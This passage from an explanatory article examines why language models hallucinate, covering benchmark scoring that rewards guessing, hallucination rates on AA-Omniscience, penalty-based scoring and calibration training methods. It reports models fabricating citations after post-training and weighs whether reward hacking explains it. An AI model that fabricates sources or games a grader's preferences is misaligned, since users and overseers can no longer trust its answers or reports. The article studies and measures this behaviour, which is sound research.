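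For the obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones, partly because the base models rarely cited anything. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, but it rose about as steeply for well-known ones. Adding three more models didn't change this result. The failed prediction is hard to interpret, because lack of knowledge alone should also cause more fabrication about obscure works than about famous ones.

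Most of the rise had already appeared once the models had learned to imitate example responses, a stage in which no grader rewards a lucky guess. So reinforcement learning with binary rewards can't be the main cause in these models. But the study can't rule out that developers chose the examples with benchmark scores in mind.

When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of responses with a fabricated citation also rose, from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. The share was only 45% when the request was for a longer answer and didn't mention citations. The increase could be reward hacking, but the models might just be following an instruction they can't carry out properly. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

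The percentages are rough. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the citations that the automated system had marked as fabricated were not fabricated. The incentive also differs from binary grading, since it comes from graders who like to see citations but don't check them.

### Hallucination rates since GPT-5

If accuracy scores make models guess, guessing should remain common as long as companies compete on accuracy. One way to check is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

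The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, not among all questions, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were 36% and 50%.

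GPT-5.5 still ranked first on the company's overall Intelligence Index. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, AA-Omniscience was one of the ten tests in that index. Kalai and colleagues feared this outcome, where a test penalises errors but has too little weight to change the ranking.

Developers have since taken different approaches. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the benchmark released in October 2026, gives enough figures to calculate how often two of the newest models guess.

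| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowers most models' scores but should have little effect on hallucination rates, which depend on the questions models get wrong or leave unanswered. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model is useful. In early September, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, and it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

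OpenAI's models have improved too. GPT-6 Astra led the original version of the benchmark in early September with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was outside the top three, so its hallucination rate was below about 65%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. The rate for Anthropic's models rose over the same period, from 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 to roughly 70% for Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's own hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra, from its internal benchmark, are harder to use because they changed on the day of the launch. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September. By 5:20 that afternoon, Astra's reported rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026),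 reported that OpenAI later restored the original figures. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in both versions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Success rates have remained the headline figures. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a set of reasoning puzzles and 100% on a hacking test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same leaderboards, but their newest models differ widely in how often they guess. Accuracy scoring can't explain that difference, so the companies' own choices must matter a lot.

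Abstaining still lowers a model's accuracy score. If Gemini 4 Carbon guessed at the questions it now leaves unanswered, and only one guess in ten was right, its accuracy would rise by almost four points. Google released it anyway, and may have trained its models with tests like AA-Omniscience in mind. That would support the view that scoring shapes behaviour, but it would also mean that a single prominent test can be enough to change behaviour even while most other benchmarks reward guessing.

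## Scoring that penalises errors and states the penalty

If accuracy scoring rewards guessing, an obvious repair is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model whose answer has a chance q of being right can expect q − L(1 − q) points for giving it. That beats the 0 points for abstaining when

q > L/(1 + L)

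The fraction on the right is the confidence target, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With no penalty, the target is 0 and a model should always guess.

Even a small penalty for errors can change a ranking. In the SimpleQA comparison from OpenAI's post, any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. At a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04 and o4-mini scores −0.51.

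Other rankings depend on which penalty the tester picks. At a penalty of 1, the full-size gpt-5-thinking, with 55% right and 40% wrong, scores 0.15 and beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scores −0.04. At a penalty of 3, it scores −0.65 and loses to the mini model's −0.56. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, so neither ranking is the correct one. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less damage than making up the weight limit of a lift.

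### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for errors are much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off in recognition systems between making errors and rejecting uncertain inputs. OpenAI's 2025 preprint lists exams that subtract points for wrong answers, or once did, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students taking these exams know the penalty, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile.

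Kalai and his co-authors want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Most earlier work on hallucination had not done this, though the preprint credits one exception. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and different models will score best at different penalties. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust its behaviour to it, so one model could, in principle, score best at every penalty.

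"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends scoring that states and applies a penalty for errors in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, rather than only in special hallucination tests. A coding benchmark, where a failed attempt may do little harm, could state a penalty of zero.

### Behavioural calibration

The desired behaviour, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration, is for a model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above the stated target and abstain whenever it is below. A model that is 80% sure of a date should give it at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9. (The preprint's definition accidentally reverses this comparison, but its formula is right.) In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala added that the target could change with the context.

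Behavioural calibration concerns what a model does, whereas ordinary calibration concerns the probabilities it assigns. A tester can check behavioural calibration without seeing those probabilities, by asking the same questions at several confidence targets and comparing the right and wrong answers. The model doesn't have to state a probability either, so users don't have to read sentences like the preprint's "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

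A model can reach the target share of right answers while still guessing on questions it should skip. Suppose it is certain of half the answers on a test and has a 10% chance of being right on each of the others. At a target of 0.5, it should abstain on the uncertain half, but it could answer everything and still be right 55% of the time. Guessing does lower its penalised score. At a penalty of 1, answering everything earns an average of 0.10 points per question, compared with 0.50 for answering only the questions it is sure of.

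### The experiment in the Nature article

Kalai and colleagues tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA's questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method has a model answer each question twice and judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the model returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

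The researchers ran the models once with only the questions (a closed rubric) and again with the scoring rule included (an open rubric). The rule gave credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. At a target of 0.75, for example, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the incentives are the same as with a 3-point penalty for errors.

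The table gives each model's average score without the mitigation, followed by its score with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
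| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the plain questions, the mitigation lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The score at a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting that score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this was about 44% without the mitigation and 14% with it. Rejecting the mitigation would therefore mean accepting about 30 percentage points more wrong answers to gain 7 points of right ones.

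With the open rubric, the mitigation raises every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. The result at zero penalty comes from a different mitigation, because abstaining is pointless there. The model instead picks the better of its two answers, which gains 1 or 2 points of accuracy. At a penalty of 1, the original mitigation raises all four scores even with the closed rubric, where the question doesn't mention the penalty. The penalty alone was therefore enough to make the mitigation worthwhile.

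Stating the rule changed how the models behaved. Without the mitigation, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question invited a best guess. In the test of OpenAI's two small models, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the instructions invited a guess. Accuracy on questions without such instructions therefore depends partly on how willing a model is to guess, and stating the scoring rule makes the comparison fairer.

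The models were still overconfident. They nearly always abstained more as the target rose, but without the mitigation all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had always abstained. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, so none of the four met the target.

### Whether models can follow a stated target

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention with a prompt alone. They asked the model for its confidence and told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also included five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

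They tested three models on PopQA, a benchmark that includes many obscure facts.

| Model | Questions answered, plain prompt → I-CALM | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% → 71% | 44% → 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% |

All three models improved, but a model that followed the payoffs correctly would be wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered. Only giving the models permission to say "I don't know" had less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama answered almost none.

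When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for errors from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's behaviour barely changed. It still answered about 69% of the questions and got about 42% of those wrong, even though at that penalty a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to about 29%, but with that reward the best policy is never to answer. Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining are mathematically interchangeable, but a model may not respond to them in the same way.

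Training offers more control, although an early attempt failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems using the instruction suggested in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They picked a random confidence target for each problem and used the matching penalty in the reward. The model abstained about equally often at every target, and too often at a target of 0.

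They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence, p, and used a simple rule outside the model to compare it with the target. They averaged the reward over all targets, giving 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises this result to other ways of weighting the targets.

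Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics, but the confidence training carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

He, He and colleagues (2026) worked out why the earlier attempt had failed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In training, the model tries each problem several times. The training method subtracts the average reward for that group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. At a penalty of 1 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at a penalty of 9 they are 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only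 in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions, and these were rare.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards for high targets without changing the point at which answering is worthwhile. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model with ordinary training.

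The model clearly responds to the target, but 81% is short of 90%. It did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, where it knew fewer than 5% of the answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary training. He and colleagues suggest that confidence control is less effective when the model lacks the knowledge. Yet a model that knows almost none of the answers should abstain almost every time, and this is the situation in which abstention matters most to the preprint's aims.

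### Would people use a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objects that frequent abstentions would drive users away and that estimating confidence requires extra computation. None of these experiments measured whether people would keep using a more cautious chatbot, so the objection about users is hard to dismiss. But abstention rates on SimpleQA exaggerate the problem, because its creators selected questions that models found difficult. A company could also set a low confidence target for casual conversation and a high one for medical advice.

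With a low target, users may lose very few right answers. He and colleagues tested RLEC on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, raising the target in steps of 0.01. At the lower targets, the share of right answers hardly changed while many wrong answers disappeared. A model can also do something more useful than refuse, such as asking what an unfamiliar abbreviation refers to or giving a season when it isn't sure of a date.

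The methods need different amounts of computation. The mitigation in the Nature article runs a model three times for each question, which would be expensive for a chatbot with many users. RLEC and I-CALM make the decision within a single response. RLEC requires extra training, but only once rather than for every question.

Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess whenever a question doesn't mention a penalty. Developers could put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but they would have to choose it without knowing what each user will ask. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect everyday use and could test whether a model recognises for itself that an error would be serious, but they consider it difficult to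 assess how harmful different errors are.

### Who has adopted it

Anthropic already uses a penalty of 1. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, calls the "net score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, a primary measure of honesty. The card reports this score on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set of difficult questions. When Anthropic had the model put more effort into reasoning, it gave more right answers, which accuracy scoring would count as an improvement, but wrong answers rose by more, so the net score fell.

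Anthropic kept the net score for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was the key metric for factual hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's evaluations. Artificial Analysis also subtracts a point for each error in AA-Omniscience.

These examples penalise errors, which is the older part of the proposal. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding the net-score rule to the prompt to make clear that the model should abstain when it is less than 50% sure. They also want such rules in the main tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, whereas Anthropic reports the net score in a chapter on honesty. Accuracy remains a common headline figure even on SimpleQA, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example. So far, stated targets have been used most clearly in research on training, including the two ByteDance studies behind the failed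 attempt and RLEC.
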